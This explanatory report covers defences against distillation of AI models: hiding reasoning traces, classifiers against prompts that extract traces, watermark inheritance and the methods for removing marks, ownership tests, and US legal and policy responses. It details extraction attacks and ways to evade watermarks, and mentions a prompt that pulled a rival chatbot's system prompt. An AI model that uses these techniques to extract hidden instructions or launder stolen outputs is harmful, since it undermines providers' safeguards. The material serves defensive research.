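When the students had plenty of room to reason, the one trained on exact traces did better on both tests. When they had little room, the one trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to reason more briefly. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits the transfer of abilities, and plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

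The results also show that a rival can recover a lot from summaries. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student's score from 1.5% to 30.6%, about four-fifths of the other student's final score. This supports Javaheri and colleagues' warning about testing too early.

Javaheri and colleagues report that simple attacks, using data easily obtained from current APIs, improved student models' reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces. OpenAI, however, found that exact traces gave a substantial advantage on hacking tests. The results may differ because of the tasks, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, or because of the data, since OpenAI's weaker student was given only the summaries.

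### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Hiding the reasoning trace does little good if customers can prompt the model to reveal it, as the summer's campaigns tried to do. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, OpenAI trained its newer models to refuse such requests while still giving normal explanations. Separate classifiers check requests for attempts to extract the trace. They also check the model's answers, and the values it passes to outside software tools, for leaked reasoning.

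OpenAI also changed its API so that GPT-6.2 ties protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

OpenAI tested the safeguards with six attacking models, which changed their approach in response to the target's answers. They had only the information available to an outside user. The table gives their average success rate:

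| Reasoning the attack sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns, so the figures do not show which change caused the improvement. The tests cover adaptive attackers, which many academic tests leave out, but people with months to work on the problem may find approaches that six models did not.

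Even a low success rate can matter to a collector with many accounts. If each attack on the current prompt took one 3-cent query, a trace would have cost about 13 cents under the old safeguards and $3.33 under the new ones. Even the higher figure is well below the $25 an expert-written example might cost. A real attack would probably take several queries, and account bans would add to the cost.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods reduced how much data distillers took by about 90–99%. The estimate comes from real traffic rather than a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the collection it detects. The range is also wide. Cutting Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges by 90% would leave about 15 million, close to the total Anthropic reported for three companies in February, while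 a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million.

### What honest customers lose

The new safeguards create extra work for software developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting long tool results. On OpenAI's newer models, these edits cause the service to discard later reasoning. The model must then redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation rather than rewriting it, and offers a tool that shortens conversations without losing the reasoning.

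Anthropic reports that its safeguards block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, but it charges for blocked requests. At that rate, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could block up to 100,000 of them. OpenAI's November document does not include a comparable figure.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes its work harder to check. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace errors in long automated tasks. Before a model deletes a file or sends a message, its trace may show that it has stopped following instructions. O'Shei accepts that traces are not always reliable, but considers them an important early warning.

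Customers can still check the final answer, the actions taken through their own tools and the summary. These may be enough for a short program with good tests, but they are less useful when a model works for hours and makes a bad decision that the summary leaves out. Customers may also mistake a rewritten trace for the model's actual working.

More worryingly, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies behind the September advisory want providers to subtly alter their replies, without telling the user, when the providers are highly confident that a request is malicious. Secrecy matters because a collector who knows that the answers are bad can discard them or switch accounts.

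An honest customer flagged by mistake is less likely than an attacker to notice altered answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Most ordinary customers have no such checks and may use a subtly wrong answer in a program or a business decision. A customer banned by mistake at least knows to appeal or use another service.

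The agencies require high confidence, which reduces this risk, but that confidence has to be very high because when collectors are rare, most of the customers flagged by even an accurate detector will be honest. *Caliber* argues that a provider can flag accounts more freely when the penalty is noise instead of a ban, but its results make this doubtful. At the 75% setting, the noise changed 39.1% of the answers to the exam questions, though some of those answers were already wrong.

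The same researchers recommend that providers check whether their detectors treat some groups of customers unfairly, and that they never alter answers in safety-critical uses. They also say customers need a way to appeal, but customers cannot appeal without knowing that the provider has altered their answers.

Altered answers can also reach people who have no account with the provider. If Moonshot passed Claude's answers to its own customers, as Anthropic alleges, a subtle error meant to spoil Moonshot's training data could have ended up in those customers' software.

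## Watermarks and other proof that a model was copied

A provider can also alter its model's answers so that it can later recognise a copy trained on them, without trying to make the copy worse. The accusations against Chinese laboratories rest mostly on account records. A trace of the altered answers in a laboratory's own model would be better evidence that the laboratory trained on them.

The trace can be a pattern the owner hid in the weights, a mark in the answers that passes to a student model, or a fingerprint, which is a feature the model has without anyone adding it. They suit different kinds of theft:

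| Evidence | How the owner checks a suspect model | If someone copied the weights | If someone trained a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the weights | Reads it from the suspect's weights with a secret key | Remains | Lost, because the student has its own weights |
| Secret trigger inputs | Sends the triggers and compares the answers | Remains | Usually lost |
| Mark in the answers | Looks for the pattern in what the suspect writes | Usually absent, because separate software adds it | Can pass to the student |
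| Fingerprint | Compares the two models' behaviour | Remains | Varies |

In 2017, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues published an early example of a watermark in a model's weights. The owner trains the model so that the signs of certain secret sums of its weights encode a hidden message, with positive for 1 and negative for 0. This helps against an employee who leaks the model file, but only if the owner can get the weights of the suspected copy.

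### Secret triggers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength*, hid a watermark in a classifier's behaviour. They assigned random categories to 100 abstract images and trained the classifier to return them, as well as to do its normal task. The owner can later send the images to a suspect's API. If there are ten categories, an independent model should match about 10 of the 100 labels by chance, and matching 30 would be nearly seven standard deviations above that.

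Anyone who copies the weights also copies the model's responses to the trigger images. A student model trained on the original's answers usually doesn't learn these responses, because the attacker has no reason to include such abstract images in the queries. A large network can also memorise 100 trigger images almost separately from its main task, so its answers to ordinary photographs reveal very little about them.

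DAWN (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by turning some of the attacker's own queries into triggers. The service returns a wrong label for fewer than 0.5% of queries and keeps a record of them. A secret key determines which queries get wrong labels, so repeating a query gives the same answer. An attacker who sent 60,000 photographs, as Orekondy and colleagues did, would receive up to 300 wrong labels. If a student model memorised them, the service's owner could identify it as a copy by comparing its answers with the record. But honest customers would also get up to one wrong answer in 200.

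In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) instead changed how the model is trained. Their method makes the network use the same internal units for triggers and ordinary inputs, so a student model that learns the ordinary task also picks up the triggers. They reported that an owner could identify a copy with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries, and that the marked models lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average.

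A later comparison was much less favourable. In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of marked image classifiers and tested how well each mark distinguished the copies from independent models. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Adi and colleagues' triggers scored 52–80 and entangled watermarks scored 49–63.

These results probably understate how well the watermarks work, because Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to reimplement the older ones from their published descriptions. In their version, entangled watermarks cut one classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 90.3%, a far larger loss than Jia and colleagues had reported. *A study on learning-based model extraction attacks and defense methods* (Xiao, 2025) reports that a newer watermark, CFW, transfers to copies more effectively and resists removal.

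### The green list

Triggers suit classifiers, which have a fixed list of answers. For language models, the standard approach is the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses a token, the software combines the preceding token or tokens with a secret key to get a number.
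2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list might contain 25% of the tokens.
3. It adds a constant, $\delta$, to the logit of every green token, then lets the model choose as usual.

If $\delta$ is 3, each green token becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the red ones. Green tokens with a combined probability of 25% would rise to 87%. But if the model gives "Paris" a 99.9% probability and "Paris" is red, the green tokens' combined probability rises only to about 2%. Predictable text, such as computer code, therefore carries a weaker watermark.

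Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones, where $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The score $z$ measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens lies above the number expected by chance. Suppose $\gamma$ is 25% and 27% of a suspect's tokens are green. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 2,700 green tokens instead of the expected 2,500, so $z$ is about 4.6. Chance would produce a score at least that high about once in 500,000 tests. Over 200 tokens, it is 54 instead of 50, so $z$ is only about 0.65, and chance would produce a score at least that high about a quarter of the time.

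Even a very faint watermark can be good evidence of copying if there is enough text. This matters because a student model inherits a much weaker watermark than its teacher's. The provider can get more text by querying the suspect model, and 10,000 tokens cost 15 cents at $15 per million.

### Students that inherit the mark

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student model picks up the watermark in its training text. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark's green list contained 25% of the vocabulary and depended on the two preceding tokens. They then trained another model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

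When only 5% of the training text was marked, the test gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$, meaning that a model never trained on marked text would produce a result this strong less than once in 100,000 tests.

That test requires the suspect model's weights, or at least its logits. The provider runs marked text through the suspect and checks whether its predicted token at each position is green. This recreates the contexts in which the suspect would have learned the mark, so it reveals much more than text the suspect generates freely. Several of the companies Anthropic accuses publish their weights, which would make the test possible.

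The evidence is stronger if the provider knows which answers the suspect received. When 5% of the student model's training text was watermarked, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ if 0.1% of the answers in the provider's records had reached the student, and below $10^{-30}$ if 10% had. Linking accounts to a company therefore also helps the provider test the company's model.

The calculation is valid only if the tester counts each combination of tokens once, because 1,000 repeats of a phrase are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. The tester must also ignore combinations that appeared in the prompt, because if the prompt contains marked text, even a model that isn't a copy may reproduce the mark.

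Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that inheritance depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the lists. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 200,000 marked answers from another model, then tested the text it wrote. They used the green list and Google's SynthID-Text, which is part of the Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text draws several candidates for each token and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, a secret function scores each candidate 0 or 1, and the higher score wins.

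The table shows typical p-values for a million tokens of the student's text:

| Preceding tokens that determine the mark | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below $10^{-25{,}000}$ | Below $10^{-4{,}000}$ |
| 1 | Below $10^{-2{,}500}$ | Below $10^{-880}$ |
| 2 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

If a watermark favours the same words regardless of the preceding tokens, the student model has to learn only one list. If the favoured words depend on the three preceding tokens, it would need to learn a separate list for each of a vast number of combinations, most of which it never sees in training. A provider that wants student models to inherit its watermark must therefore keep the rule simple, but a simple rule is also easier for a rival to work out.

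### Removing the mark

Pan and colleagues tried three ways to train a useful student without a detectable mark:

- **Paraphrasing.** Another model rewrites the target's answers before training.
- **Targeted paraphrasing.** The rewriting model also avoids words that the mark seems to favour.
- **Neutralisation.** The attacker trains on the marked answers, then corrects the student's choice of words as it writes.

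The attacker compares the student's predictions before and after training to work out which words the mark favours. Suppose that, averaged over many sentences, the chance of "large" following "the" rises from 10% to 18%. This suggests that "large" is on the green list after "the", so the attacker's software lowers the word's logit. Genuine knowledge changes the student's predictions differently from one sentence to another, so averaging mostly cancels those changes and leaves the effect of the mark.

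The table shows the results when one preceding token determined the mark. The p-values are for 30,000 tokens. Quality is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers. The student scored 2.64 on it before any training.

| Method | Green list: p-value | Green list: quality | SynthID-Text: p-value | SynthID-Text: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | $8\times10^{-79}$ | 3.99 | $2\times10^{-28}$ | 4.24 |
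| Paraphrasing | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Ordinary paraphrasing left a clear green-list watermark and lost almost half of the student model's gain. Targeted paraphrasing removed the watermark but also most of the gain. Neutralisation kept nearly all of the gain and took 3.6 hours of preparation on eight processors, compared with 31.8 hours for ordinary paraphrasing.

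Some of the mark seems to survive neutralisation, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it is thoroughly eliminated. In their results for the green list, the p-value fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000, as expected if a faint mark remained. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a $z$ of about 7. That much text costs $4.50 at $15 per million tokens. The attacker could respond by strengthening the correction.

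Neutralisation also happens outside the student's weights, so a company that publishes the weights cannot force others to apply the correction. The provider could then download the model and test its uncorrected output. The company could prevent this by training a second student on the corrected text, at further expense.

A rival that learns from several providers at once might also weaken the watermarks unintentionally. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with exactly opposite green lists, the p-value rose from about $10^{-28}$ to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case; with one green-list teacher and one SynthID-Text teacher, the watermarks were weaker but still detectable, with p-values of $6\times10^{-9}$ and 0.003. The US agencies allege that the accused Chinese companies drew on models from several American developers, so such mixtures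 may be common.

Some newer marks depend on the meaning of the text, which should make them harder to remove by paraphrasing. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) describes ReasonMark, which links the mark to the main ideas in a model's reasoning. On the same 50-to-100 scale as before, detection scored 99.3 on unaltered text, 94.4 after word deletion, 82.6 after translation and 70.5 after paraphrasing. These tests measured detection in the watermarked text itself, and a mark that survives editing does not necessarily pass to a student model trained on that text.

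Other marks are designed for distilled reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that its marks can be reliably detected with essentially no false alarms. ReasMark (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a separate scheme from ReasonMark, is meant to attribute a language model's reasoning after distillation. Any such mark works as evidence only if the student trained on the marked reasoning and kept enough of its form. A rival's model might not inherit the mark if the rival collected only final answers or heavily rewrote the reasoning.

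### Dataset inference

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed a test for copying that needs no watermark. A classifier's training examples usually lie further from the boundaries between categories than new examples do. They argued that a copy inherits some of this pattern, even if the copier never saw the training data.

The owner measures how much each of a set of training examples must change before the suspect model labels it differently. The owner then does the same for comparable examples outside the training set and tests whether the averages differ. If training examples needed half a standard deviation more change on average, one example of each kind would provide almost no evidence, but 50 of each would put the difference about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Maini and colleagues reported more than 99% confidence in their ownership claims after revealing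 only 50 training examples.

Unlike membership inference, dataset inference pools weak evidence from many records. It assumes that the owner's training data is private and that the comparison examples are otherwise just like it. If two companies trained models on the same purchased photographs, the test could flag either model as a copy of the other. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the test could also wrongly flag a model trained on different examples from the same source.

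The assumption that the training data is private is especially doubtful for language models, which developers train largely on public web pages. The provider would have to use private text that no rival could have obtained, and would also have to show that the student resembles the target because it learned from the target's answers.

### What CREDIT guarantees

CREDIT compares the embeddings of a provider's model with those of a suspected copy. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each input. The provider adds random noise to its model's embeddings, which limits how closely any other model can match them. It then sends both models the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, a measure of how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's. If the estimate is above a threshold $\tau$, the provider treats the suspect as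 a copy.

In tests on small image classifiers, CREDIT distinguished copies from independent models perfectly. One copy had mutual information of about 2.29 with the original, while an independent model had about 0.05. The method still worked when the researchers altered a copy to hide the resemblance, allowing its accuracy to fall by up to 10%. The older methods' scores in the same table are all multiples of half of 1/81, so the researchers probably compared only 81 pairs, such as nine copies with nine independent models. Perfect results on so few pairs cannot show that false claims of copying are extremely rare.

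Shen and colleagues also prove a limit on false claims. If an independent model's true mutual information with the original is close to zero, the chance of wrongly calling it a copy is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2n\tau^2}{\left[2(2k+1)\ln n\right]^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test inputs and $k$ is a setting of the estimation method. With $n=1{,}000$ (as in CREDIT's deployment example), $k=3$ and a threshold halfway between the two measured values, the limit is about 75%, and the limit on missing a copy is about the same. Getting both down to 1% would take roughly 40,000 test inputs. The proof therefore guarantees little at this scale, and the evidence that CREDIT works well comes from its experiments.

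The proof also assumes that copies score above the threshold and independent models below it, which is much of what an accused company would dispute. The owner also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which a chat service does not reveal. Shen and colleagues tested the method on images, networks of connected items and a simple word model, but not on a large language model.

### From a mark to an accusation

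Even a genuine mark does not prove that someone stole a model, because the provider may have chosen its evidence unfairly or the mark may have reached the suspect's model without theft.

*False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how a dishonest model owner could falsely accuse an independent developer of copying. Many images that fool one classifier also fool others in the same way. An accuser can search for such images and present them as secret triggers, because the suspect's model will probably give the same wrong answers. The method worked against several kinds of ownership test, and the researchers also made a false claim against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

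An accuser can similarly produce a false match with text watermarks by trying many secret keys. Among a million keys, about one should give a p-value of one in a million on any innocent model. To prevent this, owners could register their keys and triggers before the suspect model comes out, and a neutral party could check that the trigger labels are random. That party should also run the test on models known to be independent.

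Even honest owners need to allow for repeated testing. If a provider tests 10,000 published models and treats any p-value below 1% as proof of copying, it should expect to accuse about 100 innocent developers. A threshold of one in 100,000 would reduce the expected number to about 0.1.

A mark can also enter training data without the developer knowing. People publish their chats, which end up in collections of web text. Sander and colleagues point out that workers hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT to write them. Their test detected the mark when only 5% of the training text carried it, so a positive result does not show that anyone deliberately copied the model.

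Marks that identify individual customers could help show who collected the answers. *DITTO* (2025) describes schemes that encode an identifier in the text. But Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts in its February report, so each would have supplied only about 0.004% of the collected answers on average. A student model might inherit too little of any one account's mark for the provider to detect it.

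A watermark can also implicate developers who did not knowingly copy the original model. If a company distils a marked model and publishes the resulting student model, other developers may train on the student's answers and inherit a fainter mark. Even if only 25.5% of the second student's tokens were green, instead of the 25% expected by chance, a test on 120,000 tokens would give a $z$ of 4. The same could happen to a customer of Moonshot's alleged relay who trained a model on its answers without knowing that they came from Claude.

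The mark also does not prove who wrote a text. *DITTO* describes a forgery method in which an attacker trains a student model on marked text. The student inherits the mark, so its own writing appears to come from the original model. Someone could use such text to frame the provider, or spread it so that other developers' models pick up the mark.

A positive result is best treated as evidence that the provider's text, or a good imitation of it, entered the suspect's training data. Account records, payment details and the amount of marked text can help show how it got there, though this may not be enough in court.

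A watermark also cannot prevent copying. Dai and Dong class watermarking as a defence that acts only after extraction has succeeded. The provider has to find the copy, which may be impossible if a company uses it only internally. Nobody can recall weights that a rival has published. The chance of exposure may still deter companies that have a reputation or foreign customers to lose.

### Ten defences against the same attacks

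Researchers have mostly tested each defence against attacks of their own choosing. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six attacks and ten defences under common conditions. For the defence tests, the target was Qwen2.5-72B, the student was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and each attack had 1,000 queries.

The defences were tested against three of the attacks. SeqKD trains the student model on the target's answers to a fixed set of prompts. QEDKS writes follow-up questions based on earlier answers. SODA teaches the student to prefer the target's answers to its own.

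The query detectors did well only against QEDKS, whose follow-up questions look unusual. SEAT and the detector from Liu, Guo and Dong caught every batch of QEDKS queries, but SEAT caught only 5% of the SeqKD batches and the other detector caught none. PRADA caught 5% of the SeqKD batches and none from QEDKS. The tests probably understate how well the Liu, Guo and Dong detector can work, because they used batches of 50 queries and it was designed for 1,500. The false-alarm rates are unreliable because there were only four honest batches.

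Only one of the nine combinations of altered answers and attacks lowered the student's accuracy by more than about one percentage point. However, the students may have learned little that a defence could prevent. In separate tests with Llama models, accuracy with SeqKD was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000.

A fingerprint called DuFFin did worse than guessing at telling copies from unrelated models. It measures how often a suspect model chooses the same answers as the target on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies agreed with the target on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models that Liu and colleagues counted as unrelated agreed on 28–71%. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because three of those four came from the same Qwen family as the target and probably shared some of its training data. But the fourth, a Mistral model, agreed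 on 36%, a higher rate than two of the three copies.

The benchmark also tested three marks meant to pass to students. None of them reliably did. The table gives the p-values for the green-list mark based on Sander and colleagues' work:

| Attack | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| QEDKS | $2.6\times10^{-8}$ | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ |

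It is unsurprising that the copied model did not inherit the mark, because the benchmark used a four-token window. Pan and colleagues had found almost no inheritance with a window that long, even after training on 200,000 examples. A shorter window and more queries might have produced a detectable mark.

The benchmark's tests of paraphrasing and translation provide little evidence about evasion, because the students' watermarks were too weak to detect even before rewriting. The tests do show that an attacker who rewrites the answers can end up with a less accurate model. Translating the answers into French and back lowered one student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%, while paraphrasing lowered it to 56.1%.

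The QEDKS result is more worrying than the missing marks. Taken at face value, $2.6\times10^{-8}$ means that an unmarked student would score this highly less than once in 38 million tests, yet this student had trained only on unmarked answers. Liu and colleagues do not explain the result. Repeated phrases in the student's text could have caused it if the software counted them as independent evidence. A provider that tested only the marked student would have concluded that its watermark worked. If it had also tested the unmarked student, it would have wrongly accused that student's developer of training on marked text.

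## Legal claims and government sanctions

A provider that can show a rival trained on its answers still needs a legal claim against that rival. In the United States, it could sue for breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, copyright infringement or computer misuse. No American developer appears to have sued over distillation by early December 2026. In May, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) found no clear precedent on whether the practice infringes intellectual property. The closest decided cases mostly concern scraping, the automated collection of data from websites.

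In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued its rival Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway posed as a health professional to gain access and then used manipulative prompts to extract the system prompt, the chatbot's hidden instructions.

### Breach of the terms of use

To win a contract claim, a provider must show that the customer accepted its terms and broke one of them, that the provider met its own obligations, and that the breach caused a loss. The breach may be easy to prove. In 2022, a federal judge in California found that hiQ Labs had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and paying workers who used false accounts to check the data. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

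The loss is harder to prove. If the provider received its normal price for the answers, it has to show that it later lost sales to the student model and how much of that model's success came from those answers. Setting damages in advance avoids this problem. The social network X's terms set them at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day. At that rate, the damages for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would be about $2.3 million. A court might refuse to enforce a much higher rate if it looked like a punishment.

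A contract claim also requires a defendant who accepted the provider's terms. If a reseller opened the accounts, the laboratory that bought the answers may not have accepted them. The provider could argue that the laboratory induced the reseller's breach, but it would need evidence of their dealings. In 2024, Meta lost a contract claim against the scraping company Bright Data because Meta's terms did not cover public data collected without logging in. A third party that trains a model on published chats could raise a similar defence.

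Copyright law can also override a contract claim that would create a private version of copyright. A judge dismissed X's scraping claims against Bright Data in 2024 largely for this reason. Courts disagree about how broadly the principle applies, but it could weaken the contract claims of a provider that forbids the reuse of text it does not own.

### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because rivals do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly. "Improper means" include theft and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product operates by studying it.

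An answer that a provider sells to any customer is unlikely to be a trade secret, but *Compulife v. Newman* could support a claim against someone who collects answers in bulk. Compulife ran a free website that gave life-insurance quotes from its private database, and someone working for a rival used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so many by machine could be improper. In 2024, the court upheld a finding of misappropriation.

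A distillation claim would be weaker than Compulife's. Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it, whereas a language model generates its answers on request and the student model never receives the target's weights. The court also reasoned that Compulife had invited people to look up only as many quotes as a human could, which was fewer than a robot could collect. That reasoning fits an API less well, because APIs are meant for programs and honest customers send millions of requests.

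Hidden reasoning traces fit trade secret law better than visible outputs do, because providers withhold them and a collector who uses a false identity has arguably obtained them by misrepresentation. The collector could reply that the model wrote out its reasoning when asked, and that questioning a product is a form of reverse engineering. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

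### Copyright in machine-written text

A copyright claimant must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression. A provider would fail the first requirement for most of its model's answers. A federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that a work needs a human author, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign customers any rights they have in the answers. A system prompt written by an employee is a better candidate for protection.

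Copyright protects wording, not the ability to solve a problem, so a student model that learns a method without reproducing the text may not infringe. Training it can still involve unlawful copying. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge ruled in 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions while building a rival legal search tool. The judge rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without consent, mainly because the two products competed. The ruling may not extend to text generated by a model, because human editors wrote the summaries, and Ross appealed.

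American developers might not welcome a similar copyright victory over a distiller, because they rely on fair use themselves. In June 2025, a California judge accepted that defence for Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books but let claims over pirated copies proceed. If a developer persuaded a court to read fair use narrowly against a distiller, authors could cite that ruling against the developer.

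### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company that sues must usually show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating the intrusion can count towards that amount.

Breaking a rule about how information may be used is probably not enough to violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. A paying customer who trains a model on a machine-learning service's answers could make the same argument.

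Evading a ban is legally riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. A laboratory that returns to a service through new accounts after a clear warning would be in a similar position.

Using intermediaries may not protect the laboratory either. In 2024, a jury found that Booking.com had broken the Act by getting others to take data from Ryanair's website. The judge overturned the verdict the next year because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in qualifying losses. A provider that investigates thousands of false accounts should find that threshold easier to meet, so a claim under the Act looks like its best legal option against organised account fraud.

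### Reaching a foreign company

Supporters of government action argue that private claims are of little use against companies abroad. Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera is a partial exception. In 2024, an appeals court upheld more than $400 million in trade-secret damages, including damages for foreign sales. But the case had already lasted seven years, Hytera sold radios in the United States, and Motorola could show that former employees had taken thousands of documents.

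A laboratory with no American assets could ignore a US judgment. Suing would also require a provider to disclose evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far withheld, including how they detect collectors. Criminal charges carry heavier penalties, but according to Just Security, the United States would struggle to enforce them against people in China.

### Measures in Washington

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued memorandum NSTM-4. It commits the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The memorandum creates no new offence or penalty.

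In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The government's other main option is the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying listed organisations with controlled American technology. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not added any company to the list over distillation by 15 October.

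Congress has considered several bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The act would create a public list of attackers and, according to FDD Action (2026), authorise sanctions and Entity List placement. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $35 million in spending through 2031 if Congress provides the money (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Another bipartisan proposal focuses on defence and would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

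| Measure | Last known step | Position in November and early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Issued 23 April | Policy only, with no penalties |
| House bill, H.R. 8283 | Committee approval, 22 April | Supporters still seeking passage on 15 November |
| Senate bill, S. 5252 | Introduced and sent to committee, 5 August | No sign of a vote |
| NIST guidance bill | Made public 22 October | No sign of a vote |
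| Entity List or sanctions over distillation | None by 15 October | Supporters still calling for listings on 15 November |

The November date comes from *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), which argues for both the House bill and Entity List action. Five days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report whose recommendations included "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". None of the bills appears to have become law by early December, and any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

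### The Hagerty and Kim bill

The strongest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act. Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it with two other senators. The process would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would identify foreign companies and people that had carried out "model extraction attacks", along with certain sellers of fraudulent accounts.
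2. It would publish a list of the attackers.
3. Within 210 days, officials would add the organisations it had identified, and their majority-owned subsidiaries, to the Entity List.
4. The President would block the property of everyone identified if it was in the United States or under an American's control, and prohibit transactions in it.

*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) describes the bill as authorising these penalties, but the bill's text makes both mandatory by using "shall". The President could waive them only after certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

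The broad definition of an attack would cover using false accounts, evading location limits, or breaking a provider's ban on using its answers to train another model. It sets no minimum number of queries, so a British researcher who trained a small model on a few thousand answers could meet it. These sanctions apply only to foreigners, so an American company could not face them for doing the same.

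The bill covers account sellers that are based in China, work under a Chinese company's direction or extract models themselves. It might not cover an independent seller in Singapore that only supplied accounts to a Chinese laboratory, although many of the accounts in Moonshot's alleged relay appeared to be in Singapore.

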